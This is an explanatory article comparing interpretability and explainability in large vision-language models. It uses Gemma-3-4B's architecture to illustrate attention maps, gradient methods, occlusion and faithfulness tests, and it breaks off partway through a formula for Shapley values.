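# Interpretability versus explainability in large vision-language models

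## How a vision-language model turns an image and a question into an answer

A large vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, or a score for how well an image and a text match. People use VLMs to read receipts, describe photographs and answer questions about diagrams. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs are good. Nobody writes the rules it follows, so the reason for any one output lies somewhere in the arithmetic on those numbers. Researchers look for that reason in two ways, which the survey *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls interpretability and explainability. In the survey, interpretability concerns internal structure that a person can understand directly, from input to output, while explainability concerns techniques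 that analyse a model's behaviour from outside, after training.

Both kinds of work assume some knowledge of how a model gets from an image to an answer. Gemma-3-4B, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, is a convenient example. A successor family has since appeared, but anyone can download the older model, its design is common, and Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used it in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* to try to follow individual computations from image to answer. Suppose a user gives it a photograph of a red bus and asks, "What colour is the bus?"

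Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns during training, and they stay the same for every user and every picture. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) counts about 4.3 billion of them in this model: 417 million in the part that processes images, 675 million in the part that turns words into vectors, and 3,209 million in the rest. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, so they differ from one photograph to the next.

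### From pixels to image tokens

The software first resizes the photograph to 896 by 896 pixels. Some mistakes arise at this step, before any network runs. Google DeepMind notes that small objects can disappear and text can become unreadable when the original is large or far from square. An optional procedure crops such pictures and processes the pieces separately.

The model next divides the image into small square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, a type of network originally designed for translating text, can classify images very well if it receives such patches in place of words. An image of height H and width W, divided into patches of P by P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches. Gemma's patches measure 14 by 14 pixels, so N = 896²/14² = 4,096, a grid of 64 by 64. With three colour values per pixel, each patch contains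 588 numbers. A learned matrix converts these into a vector of 1,152 numbers, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid.

The 4,096 vectors then go through the vision encoder, a transformer that processes only images. Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* lists 27 layers for it. A layer is one step of the computation that takes in a list of vectors and returns a list of the same size with altered contents. In each layer, every patch can take in information from every other patch.

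A connector links the encoder to the language model. In Gemma 3, the connector averages the vectors in each block of four by four patches, which reduces 4,096 vectors to 256 (Ji, 2025, *Gemma explained*). It also converts them from the encoder's width of 1,152 to the language model's width of 2,560. The results are the image tokens. Each corresponds loosely to a square of 56 by 56 pixels in the resized photograph. Because the encoder has already mixed information across the whole picture, the token over the bus's front wheel may also contain information about the street or the sky.

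The question takes a shorter route. A tokenizer splits it into words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, and a table supplies a vector of 2,560 numbers for each. If the question comes to six tokens, the language model receives a single sequence of 262 vectors, leaving aside the few that mark the turns of the conversation:

[p₁, …, p₂₅₆, e₁, …, e₆]

Here p stands for an image token and e for a word token. From here on, the same layers process both. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) show that an encoder and a language model can be joined into a VLM by training only a small connector. They trained the connector on images with captions and left the parameters of the encoder and the language model unchanged.

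Some newer models depart from this plan. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version with no vision encoder. A single matrix of 35 million parameters converts patches of 48 by 48 pixels into input for the language model, whereas the family's larger models use an encoder of 550 million parameters. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) use software that translates each image into a series of codes from a fixed list of 131,072, which are part of the model's vocabulary, along with words. Such a model can train on images as it does on text, by predicting the next code. Investigators can examine a separate visual stage in Gemma 3, but in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 nearly all the visual processing takes place in the language model's own layers.

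### Mixing image and words

Gemma-3-4B's language model, or decoder, has 34 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformer layers in a way that much later research relies on. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position rather than replacing it. The running total at each position, which is the original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, is called the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself. It carries information from earlier layers to later ones, and whatever one layer adds remains until another layer cancels it.

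Every layer adds to the stream twice. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified and without the steps that rescale the vectors:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_new = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head compares the query q at i with the key k at every position j on which it may draw, and turns the results into weights:

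aᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

The softmax function converts a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1, and d is the length of the query, 256 in this model. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at i. In the bus example, a head at the end of the question could give most of its weight to the image tokens that cover the bus, bringing information about colour to the position where the model will produce its answer. The Gemma documentation lists eight heads per layer. Yang and colleagues give 34, probably by mistake, since that is the number of layers.

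Image tokens exchange information in both directions, as Ji explains, while a word token can draw only on the tokens before it. So when the photograph precedes the question, no information from the question reaches the image tokens. At each layer, the model computes the same 256 image vectors whether the user asks about the bus's colour or the number of its passengers, and relevant information is selected at the word tokens. Most layers also have a reach of 1,024 tokens, but one image and a short question fit easily within that limit.

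The second addition comes from the feed-forward network (FFN), which works on each position separately. It expands the 2,560 numbers to 10,240, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result back to 2,560. The 10,240 intermediate values are the layer's neurons. Ferrando and colleagues equivalently describe each neuron as responding to some pattern in the stream and adding its own fixed vector in proportion to the strength of the response.

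After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If "red" has a much higher probability than any other token, the software will almost certainly choose it. The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again for the next one, repeating this until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

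The final vector is a sum, so if the last rescaling is treated as fixed, the score for "red" is also a sum, with one contribution from each of the 272 heads, one from each of the 34 feed-forward networks, and one from the vector that entered the first layer. Ferrando and colleagues use this to measure how much a component contributes directly to a prediction. The direct contribution leaves out whatever the component supplied to later layers, which may be most of its effect. There is also a lot of data. For one word of the answer, the totals in the residual stream after each layer come to about 23 million activations across 262 positions.

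### Models that only score a match

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a VLM of a different design. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it from an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which reduces its input to a single vector. The output is the cosine similarity of the two, a number between −1 and 1:

similarity = (I · T) / (|I| |T|)

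OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch, training raised the similarity between matching images and texts and lowered it for the more than one billion mismatched pairs. OpenAI had first tried a model that predicted the words of each caption, but it learned too slowly. Predicting only which text belonged to which image was much more efficient.

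CLIP cannot answer the question about the bus in words, but a user can give it the captions "a photo of a red bus" and "a photo of a blue bus" and take the one with the higher score. Explaining the result then means accounting for one number, and CLIP combines image and text only in the final multiplication that produces it. For a generative model like Gemma, an explanation has to cover a new set of probabilities for every word, each dependent on the words already written, and the model mixes image and text in every layer. The two designs are still related, since Gemma 3's vision encoder is a version of SigLIP, a Google model trained with a variant of CLIP's objective.

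### Three questions about one answer

Someone who asks "Why did the model answer red?" may want to know any of at least three things. The first is which parts of the input mattered, such as the pixels of the bus, a red awning behind it, or the word "bus" in the question. The second is what the model computed on the way to its answer, and with which of its parts. The third is what in the training data led the model to give this answer. For example, a model trained on thousands of images of red London buses might answer "red" even when the photograph is too dark to show any colour.

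*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of attribution in a common form. Each uses a function that assigns scores for a given model and input. Feature attribution scores the features of the input, component attribution scores parts of the model such as neurons, heads or layers, and data attribution scores the training examples. Separate research communities developed the three and gave similar ideas different names. According to the paper, they also share basic techniques, the simplest of which is to remove something and measure the change. This requires only one more run of the model when an image patch is removed, but strictly requires retraining the model when a training example is removed.

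The common form leaves part of the second question unanswered. A score can show that a head in layer 20 was important for "red" without showing whether the head carried the colour over from the image, suppressed a competing word, or did something else.

### What an investigator can get hold of

A person's access to the model determines which of these questions they can pursue. The usual terms for levels of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

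| The investigator has | Term in Casper and colleagues | In the bus example, this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text only | Black-box | Repainting the bus in the photograph and reading the new answer |
| Output probabilities too | One form of grey-box | Noticing that "red" has become less likely although the answer is still "red" |
| The weights | White-box | Recording or altering any activation in any layer |
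| The weights and the training data | White-box plus one form of outside-the-box | Searching the training set for pictures of buses |

Each of the first three rows includes the one before it, but training data do not really belong in that sequence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats outside-the-box access separately for this reason, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats information about a model as a separate dimension from access to the model. A company could show an auditor its data but not its weights, or publish only the weights.

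Many developers release a model's weights but not its training data. *AMALIA-VL* (2026), a paper on a Portuguese VLM, gives Qwen, Gemma and GLM as examples. Some other projects train a language model further on open image-and-text data, but outsiders cannot reproduce the model's original training. Some models are fully open, such as Apertus 1.5. Xu and colleagues released its weights and a list of downloadable training datasets. Charnock and colleagues report that even the outside evaluators whom companies invite to test their most capable closed models often have only the outputs to work from, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.

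Some parts of a model can also be more open than others. Developers have long taken their vision encoders from CLIP or SigLIP, neither of which is fully open, as *OpenVision 2* (2025) points out. Gemma-3-4B has such an encoder, and its language model learned partly by imitating another model's output probabilities, so a complete account of its training data would have to include the data used to train that other model.

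## What separates interpretability from explainability

Dang and colleagues wrote their definitions for multimodal models, but the distinction between understandable internal structure and post-hoc analysis, which is done from outside after training, is older than those models. By these definitions, a short list of rules for sorting photographs is interpretable and Gemma-3-4B is not. Someone could still try to explain Gemma's answer about the bus by covering parts of the photograph and seeing when the answer changes.

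The survey does not strictly follow this distinction. Before making it, Dang and colleagues define both terms together, as the ability to explain something or present it in terms that people understand. They also place research on neurons and layers under "Model Explainability", though these are parts of a model's internal structure. Such inconsistency is common in the field, and some of it goes back to the papers that introduced the terms.

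### Where the terms come from

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He sorted the meanings he found into transparency, which is about how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which is about what else people can learn from a trained model, for example through a written justification, a picture of what it has learned, or a similar case. He added that the division was not absolute.

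Lipton distinguished three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will always arrive at the same solution.

Gemma-3-4B has none of these properties. Passing 262 vectors through the 3.2 billion parameters of its language model takes roughly 840 billion multiplications, and a person doing one per second would need about 27,000 years to finish. The model's individual weights have no evident meaning, and nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will succeed on a new problem.

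Lipton argued that even simple models such as linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. A parameter with an obvious label can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. He also pointed out that people can give reasons for their decisions although nobody can inspect the procedure their brains followed, so human decisions allow post-hoc explanation without transparency.

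Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". Many later papers repeat this definition, which covers both of Lipton's groups. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separated the two terms. She contrasted explaining a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, with building an interpretable model from the start, and argued for the latter wherever decisions have serious consequences. Dang and colleagues' definitions resemble hers.

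Many researchers do not distinguish interpretability from explainability. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the two words interchangeably while acknowledging that others distinguish them. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) reports that a House of Lords review of AI found in 2017 that expert witnesses did the same. Lipton wrote of "post-hoc interpretability", which would be a contradiction in terms for Dang and colleagues. According to the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists.

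### Two questions in one definition

Interpretability and explainability are hard to separate partly because the usual definitions combine two distinctions. The first is when the understanding is obtained, either through how developers built or trained the model or through later analysis. The second is where the investigator looks, either inside the model, at weights and activations, or outside it, at inputs and outputs. Dang and colleagues pair understanding by design with looking inside the model, and later analysis with looking outside it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) similarly links transparency to how a model functions internally and post-hoc interpretation to how it behaves. But the two distinctions can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

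| | Inside: weights and activations | Outside: inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| By design | Concept bottleneck model | Written rationale, if developers trained the model to give one |
| After training | Sparse autoencoder | Heatmap made by covering parts of the image |

A concept bottleneck model must first predict named concepts, such as "has wheels" or "has two decks", and then compute its answer from them. A written rationale is an explanation that the model itself writes. A heatmap scores each region of an image by its importance to the answer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

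Dang and colleagues' definitions fit the concept bottleneck model and the heatmap well. They don't clearly cover the sparse autoencoder, which people use to study the internal structure of models that weren't designed to be understood. The written rationale is also hard to classify, because a model can learn to produce one without its internal structure becoming any easier to follow.

Every entry in the table also fits its place a little awkwardly. In a concept bottleneck model, a person can follow the step from concepts to answer, but an ordinary opaque network usually produces the concepts from the pixels. Some versions weaken the bottleneck as well. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe hybrids that compute the answer as

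y = f(c, z)

where c stands for the named concepts and z for further activations with no assigned meaning. The more the answer depends on z, the less the concepts account for it. Gao and colleagues still class the hybrids as interpretable by design, as a compromise that gives up some of the correspondence between explanation and computation in return for better performance.

Heatmaps differ in how much access to the model they require. Making one by covering patches of the photograph requires only the model's outputs. Another common technique needs the weights, because it calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the score for "red". Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, arrange post-hoc methods by how much information they use, from those that only run the model to those that use all its weights and operations. Heatmaps can also be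 made from attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar list attention among intrinsic methods, their term for those that depend on a model's design, but Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, classify attention heatmaps as post-hoc explanation.

A rationale written after the model has answered cannot have influenced that answer. If the model writes its rationale first, each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the rationale is both an output and a step in the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat both cases as post-hoc.

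A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers use to examine the model they are studying. They have to train it separately, and it reproduces the model's activations with some error, so a flaw in the resulting explanation may come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be wrong in any of the four positions. Jacovi and Goldberg separate two easily confused qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people.

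Suppose the photograph of the bus is too dark to show any colour, and the model answers "red" because its training data contained thousands of red London buses. When the user asks why, the model writes that the side panels of the bus are red. The answer may be correct and the explanation is plausible, but the explanation is false because no colour in the photograph contributed to the answer. Training can encourage such explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a text generator is trained on human-written explanations. The generator learns what a good explanation looks like, but nothing in the procedure ties its text to the computation behind the answer.

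False explanations can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show which ones influenced a model's output. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the explanations that look better, so they accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The system would therefore look successful in a study that measured only users' performance.

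Asking people to rate explanations does not show whether the explanations are faithful to the model's reasoning, since anyone who could recognise the true explanation would already understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it gives the judge unwarranted confidence in the prediction.

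Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method then fails if it explains two such models differently. An explanation that is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, fails if its decisions differ from those of the original.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If slightly brightening the photograph leaves the answer "red" unchanged but moves the heatmap from the bus to the sky, the heatmap fails.
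- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Erasing the regions with the highest scores should then change the answer, and erasing those with the lowest scores should not.

All three assumptions are questionable, and Jacovi and Goldberg say the field relies on them but don't defend them. Independence fails in a photograph of two red buses, where covering either bus doesn't change the answer "red", although each is evidence for it. The assumption about identical predictions is also doubtful. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that two models with the same inputs and outputs may compute those outputs in radically different ways, one from robust features of the data and the other from accidental correlations.

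An explanation is unlikely to pass every test, because it is simpler than the computation it describes and some input will expose what it leaves out. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and groups of inputs. A heatmap method might be reliable enough for questions about colour but useless for those that require counting.

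They hold models built to be understood to the same standard, because calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still needs checking. Their example is attention weights. Some researchers considered these inherently interpretable because they show how much a model draws on each position, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they were faithful explanations.

### Is mechanistic interpretability post-hoc?

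Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer the internal computation of a trained network and to test the result by intervention, which means changing an input or activation to see what happens. The analysis usually comes after training, as explainability does in Dang and colleagues' account, but it focuses on the network's internal structure.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call mechanistic interpretability a third variety, distinct from interpretability by design and post-hoc interpretability. In their account, post-hoc methods produce explanations that correlate with a model's behaviour, but these may be "just-so stories" that happen to fit the inputs someone tried. Mechanistic research tries to recover the procedure that the trained network already uses to get from input to output. They call an ideal description of this procedure the ur-explanation.

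This leads them to a stricter standard of faithfulness. Suppose an explanation predicts activations sᵢ at each layer i, while the model actually computes xᵢ. The explanation has what they call explanatory faithfulness, over a given set of inputs, to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. For example, an explanation might say that Gemma first locates the bus and then reads its colour. This explanation might predict "red" every time even if Gemma registers the colours of all regions first and selects the bus later. It would then be behaviourally faithful, but comparing the intermediate layers would show that the order is wrong.

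Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must explain the network itself, not the surrounding software, such as the program that resizes images. It must also refer to things that really exist in the network, give an unbroken chain of causes, and be falsifiable.

It is hard to settle whether something "really exists" in a network, so some researchers use Harding's three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents a property such as redness. The pattern must carry information about redness. Removing that information must make the model worse at tasks that depend on it. Inserting the pattern while the model processes an image of a blue bus must make the model more likely to mistake the bus for a red one.

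Kadem and Zheng also treat mechanistic interpretability as a separate field. They stress that it studies how a model solves a whole class of problems, while post-hoc methods such as heatmaps explain individual predictions. They concede that the categories overlap and that one technique can serve different purposes.

The case for a third variety depends on there being a procedure to recover and on people being able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the procedure's existence by adapting an argument from the philosophy of science: it would be a miracle if networks predicted new cases so well while nothing inside them corresponded to the world. This is a reasonable argument that successful networks have captured real regularities, but it gives much weaker support to their further claim that each network has a single correct ur-explanation. They describe the idea that people could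 understand such an explanation as a conjecture and offer no argument for it. If a model relies on concepts that no person can grasp, its ur-explanation will be of little use.

Gao and colleagues class sparse autoencoders and causal interventions as post-hoc because both apply external tools to a model that is already fixed. They mainly object that most such tools approximate the model's computation. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction differs slightly from the activations the model used, so an explanation based on its features may miss something that mattered. Interventions partly avoid this problem by acting on the model's real components, but they produce many small findings that researchers find hard to combine into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

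Gao and colleagues call a method intrinsic if its readable components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A concept bottleneck meets this definition. An attention head is on the path, but a person cannot readily tell what it does. A feature from a sparse autoencoder may be readable, but it is not on the path, because the original model runs without the autoencoder.

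Barez and colleagues draw the boundaries differently, calling an analysis mechanistic if it engages with a model's internals and uses interventions to support claims about cause and effect. They describe the use of sparse autoencoders and similar tools to recover simpler units from tangled activations as post-hoc, but they don't apply that label to the whole field. The same chapter covers models that developers train to be "mechanistically interpretable by construction", for example by forcing most of the weights to zero, and according to the survey, concept bottleneck models could count as mechanistic too. In this usage, "mechanistic" describes a kind of evidence that investigators can gather whether or not the model was designed to be understood.

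These positions conflict less than their labels suggest. Gao and colleagues classify an analysis by when it takes place and what tools it needs, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify it by what it is meant to recover, so one can accept both classifications of the same sparse autoencoder.

How far to trust a mechanistic explanation depends on whether it correctly describes the model's own computation. Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes applies if the explanation is one more approximation from outside that computation, but is much weaker if the description is accurate. Calling the method a third variety does not show that it describes the computation correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some published mechanistic explanations match the model poorly from layer to layer, and noticeably change its performance when researchers substitute them for part of the original computation.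 Someone who wants to rely on such an explanation should check it against the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs.

### Two sets of beliefs and three alternatives

Madsen and colleagues trace the division between intrinsic and post-hoc research to different beliefs. Researchers on the intrinsic side believe that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as black boxes. Those on the post-hoc side believe that black boxes can also be explained, though this may be very difficult, and that black boxes will remain useful for a wider range of tasks.

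Madsen and colleagues think neither approach has achieved much. Most companies lack the expertise to build a specialised interpretable model, so they use an existing general-purpose one and consider explanations later. Many models that researchers present as interpretable are only partly so. A neural module network, for example, answers a question by assembling a readable program such as "find, filter, take the largest number". But each step is an opaque network, and there is little guarantee that it performs the operation it is named after.

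*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, a position paper, argues against post-hoc methods by citing promising techniques that later failed. Different methods of scoring the importance of inputs give conflicting results for the same prediction. Researchers also train probes, small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Some studies found that probes performed equally well when the network was untrained or the data randomised, which suggests that a successful probe may reveal little about what the network has learned. The paper's verdict is sweeping, but it mentions mechanistic interpretability only briefly, as an emerging field, so its criticisms do not settle what intervention experiments can achieve.

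The paper proposes three alternatives, all of which train a general-purpose model so that explanations of its outputs become accurate, or at least easier to check. They belong mostly in the upper right of the table, since the training is supposed to make the explanations trustworthy without giving the model an internal structure that people can read.

Alternatively, a separate program can select part of the input as the explanation, such as the patches that show the bus, and the model can be trained to answer from that part. If the program is a network trained together with the model, it might learn to select patches on the left when the answer is "red" and patches on the right when it is "blue". The model could then infer the answer from the position of the patches and ignore the bus. Training the two separately avoids this, but the explanations may still be unfaithful on unfamiliar inputs.

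Another approach is to make faithfulness easier to measure. Covering the bus with a grey square makes the image unlike anything in ordinary training data, so the answer may change just because the image is strange. If training includes many partly covered images, the model can handle them normally, and a change in the answer is more likely to be due to what the square covered. Madsen and colleagues cite successful demonstrations with the text models RoBERTa and GPT-2, neither of which needed a new architecture. An investigator can then search for the explanation that scores best on the test. The search is difficult because Gemma's 256 image tokens alone allow 2²⁵⁶ selections, or about 10⁷⁷.

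The last approach is a model that explains itself, as chatbots do when a user asks the reason for an answer. In principle this has an advantage over an outside method, because the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so the explanation could draw on everything that led to the answer. But the explanation now also comes from a black box, and the model learns to explain from examples written or approved by people who do not know how it works. Madsen and colleagues consider the approach dangerous without solid evidence that the explanations are faithful. In 2024 they knew of no method for making the explanations faithful and only a few ways to measure whether they were.

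## Explaining an answer by the parts of the input that mattered

Most post-hoc explanations of a VLM's answer are heatmaps, also called attribution maps. Some methods score the words of the prompt as well as regions of the image. The scores usually come from attention weights, gradients, the effect of covering parts of the input, or Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Unlike an explanation in words, a map marks a region that someone can cover to see whether the answer changes.

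### Attention maps

When Gemma-3-4B is about to write "red", every head has given each image token j an attention weight aᵢⱼ, where i is the last position in the sequence. The 256 weights from one head form a grid of 16 by 16, which software can stretch over the photograph. With 272 heads, there are 272 such grids for a single word. Investigators usually average the H heads of a layer,

mⱼ = (1/H) Σₕ aᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾

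and then pick a layer.

One layer's map leaves out whatever moved between positions in earlier layers. The word "bus" in the question may have collected information from the image in layer 10 and passed it to the last position in layer 20. The map for layer 20 would then give a high weight to a word and a low one to the picture of the bus. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, follows attention back through all L layers. If A₍ₗ₎ is the averaged attention matrix of layer l, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the vector that the residual stream carries forward unchanged, then

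Ã₍ₗ₎ = ½(A₍ₗ₎ + I)

R = Ã₍L₎ · … · Ã₍₂₎ · Ã₍₁₎

The entry of R for the last position and an image token adds up the weights along every route between them. Rollout treats all heads as equally important, even though a head can attend strongly to the bus and add almost nothing to the residual stream. It also ignores the feed-forward networks and the content of the value vectors.

Attention in VLMs also gathers on tokens that have little to do with the question, called attention sinks. *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) compared attention maps with the labelled objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. When the peak of an averaged map missed the object, it landed on a sink in 90 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Leaving out the sinks raised the share of peaks that landed on the object by 13 to 50 percentage points. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) examined four VLMs on 1,800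 image-question pairs and found that a disproportionate share of their attention fell along the image border.

A map that highlights the right region may still not explain the answer. According to *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), the deeper layers of VLMs often focus on the relevant evidence even when the answer is wrong. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested the common belief that sharply focused attention indicates a trustworthy answer. Across 3,090 examples from three families of models, the correlation between focus and correctness was 0.001. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points, so some answers did depend on information in those patches.

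Covering nearly a third of an image could hurt performance wherever the patches lie, so such a drop is more informative when compared with the drop from covering random patches. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) makes this comparison for a model with a dedicated component for finding relevant regions. The model answered 83.8% of questions correctly on the V\* Bench test. Its accuracy fell to 77.7% when the researchers masked random regions and to 36.5% when they masked the same number of regions chosen by the component's attention. Attention in a model of this design can therefore identify regions that matter, but this finding does not carry over to the averaged attention of an ordinary VLM.

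### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score for "red", here called s, would change if some number inside the model changed slightly. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017 for image classifiers, combines gradients with activations. In a VLM, let hⱼₖ be the k-th number in the vector at image token j, in a chosen layer with N image tokens. Then

wₖ = (1/N) Σⱼ ∂s/∂hⱼₖ

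mⱼ = max(0, Σₖ wₖhⱼₖ)

The weight wₖ estimates whether increasing the k-th number would raise the score for "red", on average over the image. A token scores highly if its vector has large values for the numbers that raise the "red" score. Taking the maximum with zero removes tokens that count against the answer.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined gradients with the idea behind rollout. Their relevancy propagation multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of s with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads:

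Ā = averageₕ max(0, ∂s/∂A⁽ʰ⁾ ⊙ A⁽ʰ⁾)

R ← R + ĀR

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. R starts as the identity matrix, so each token is at first relevant only to itself, and the method updates R once per layer. After the last update, the row for the last position contains a score for every earlier token. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes the version for models with separate image and text streams. That version tracks relevance within and between the two streams. Gemma needs only one matrix because image and word tokens share a sequence.

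Suppose one head gives the red awning a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of −1, and another gives the bus a weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 2. Plain attention ranks the awning above the bus. Relevancy propagation discards the awning, because more attention to it would lower the score for "red", and gives the bus a score of 0.4, averaged over the two heads. Using gradients does not remove the problem of sinks. In *Bits, Not Boxes*, 71 to 98% of relevancy maps' misses also landed on sinks.

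A gradient describes only very small changes, while a user may want to know what would happen without the bus. Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up gradients on the way from a baseline image b, often black, to the photograph x:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xⱼ(b + α(x − b)) dα

These scores add up to s(x) − s(b), the whole difference between the photograph and the baseline.

### Covering parts of the image

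Occlusion, a method that Zeiler and Fergus used in 2014, covers one region at a time and records the loss in probability:

oⱼ = p("red" | x) − p("red" | x with region j covered)

On an 8 by 8 grid this takes 65 runs of the model, one for each cell and one for the full image. RISE covers many random combinations of regions and scores each region by the average probability when it was visible. LIME also covers random combinations, then fits a linear formula to the results:

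p ≈ w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ

Here zⱼ is 1 if region j is visible and 0 if not. Images closer to the original count for more in the fit, and the fitted weights wⱼ are the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) warn in *MM-SHAP* that LIME can give very different results depending on how close an image must be to the original to count heavily.

Because these methods change the input, a drop in probability shows that the change made a difference. No drop is harder to interpret. In the photograph of two red buses, occlusion gives each bus a score near zero. It helps to separate sufficiency from necessity, as Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, do for any set of regions S:

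Suff(S) = p(answer | only S visible)

Necc(S) = 1 − p(answer | S removed)

Either bus is sufficient for "red" and neither is necessary.

The two standard tests of attribution maps are deletion and insertion. A deletion test removes regions of the image in order of their scores, highest first, and tracks the probability of the original answer, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. Researchers plot the probability as regions are removed or restored and summarise each test by the area under the curve.

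On these tests, the ranking of methods depends on the task. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on six VLMs, using a deletion measure in which higher values mean more damage to the model's prediction. When Qwen3-VL named the main object in a picture, relevancy propagation scored 0.44, Grad-CAM 0.30 and attention 0.18. When it answered questions, the order was reversed, with attention at 0.80, Grad-CAM at 0.75 and relevancy propagation at 0.65. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to measure faithfulness separately for each model and task seems right for VLMs.

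### Shapley values

Shapley (1953) proposed a way to divide a reward fairly among players who cooperate. In machine learning, the players are parts of the input and the reward is the model's output. Let val(S) be the output when only the tokens in S are visible and the rest are masked. The Shapley value of token j, out of n tokens, is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)]

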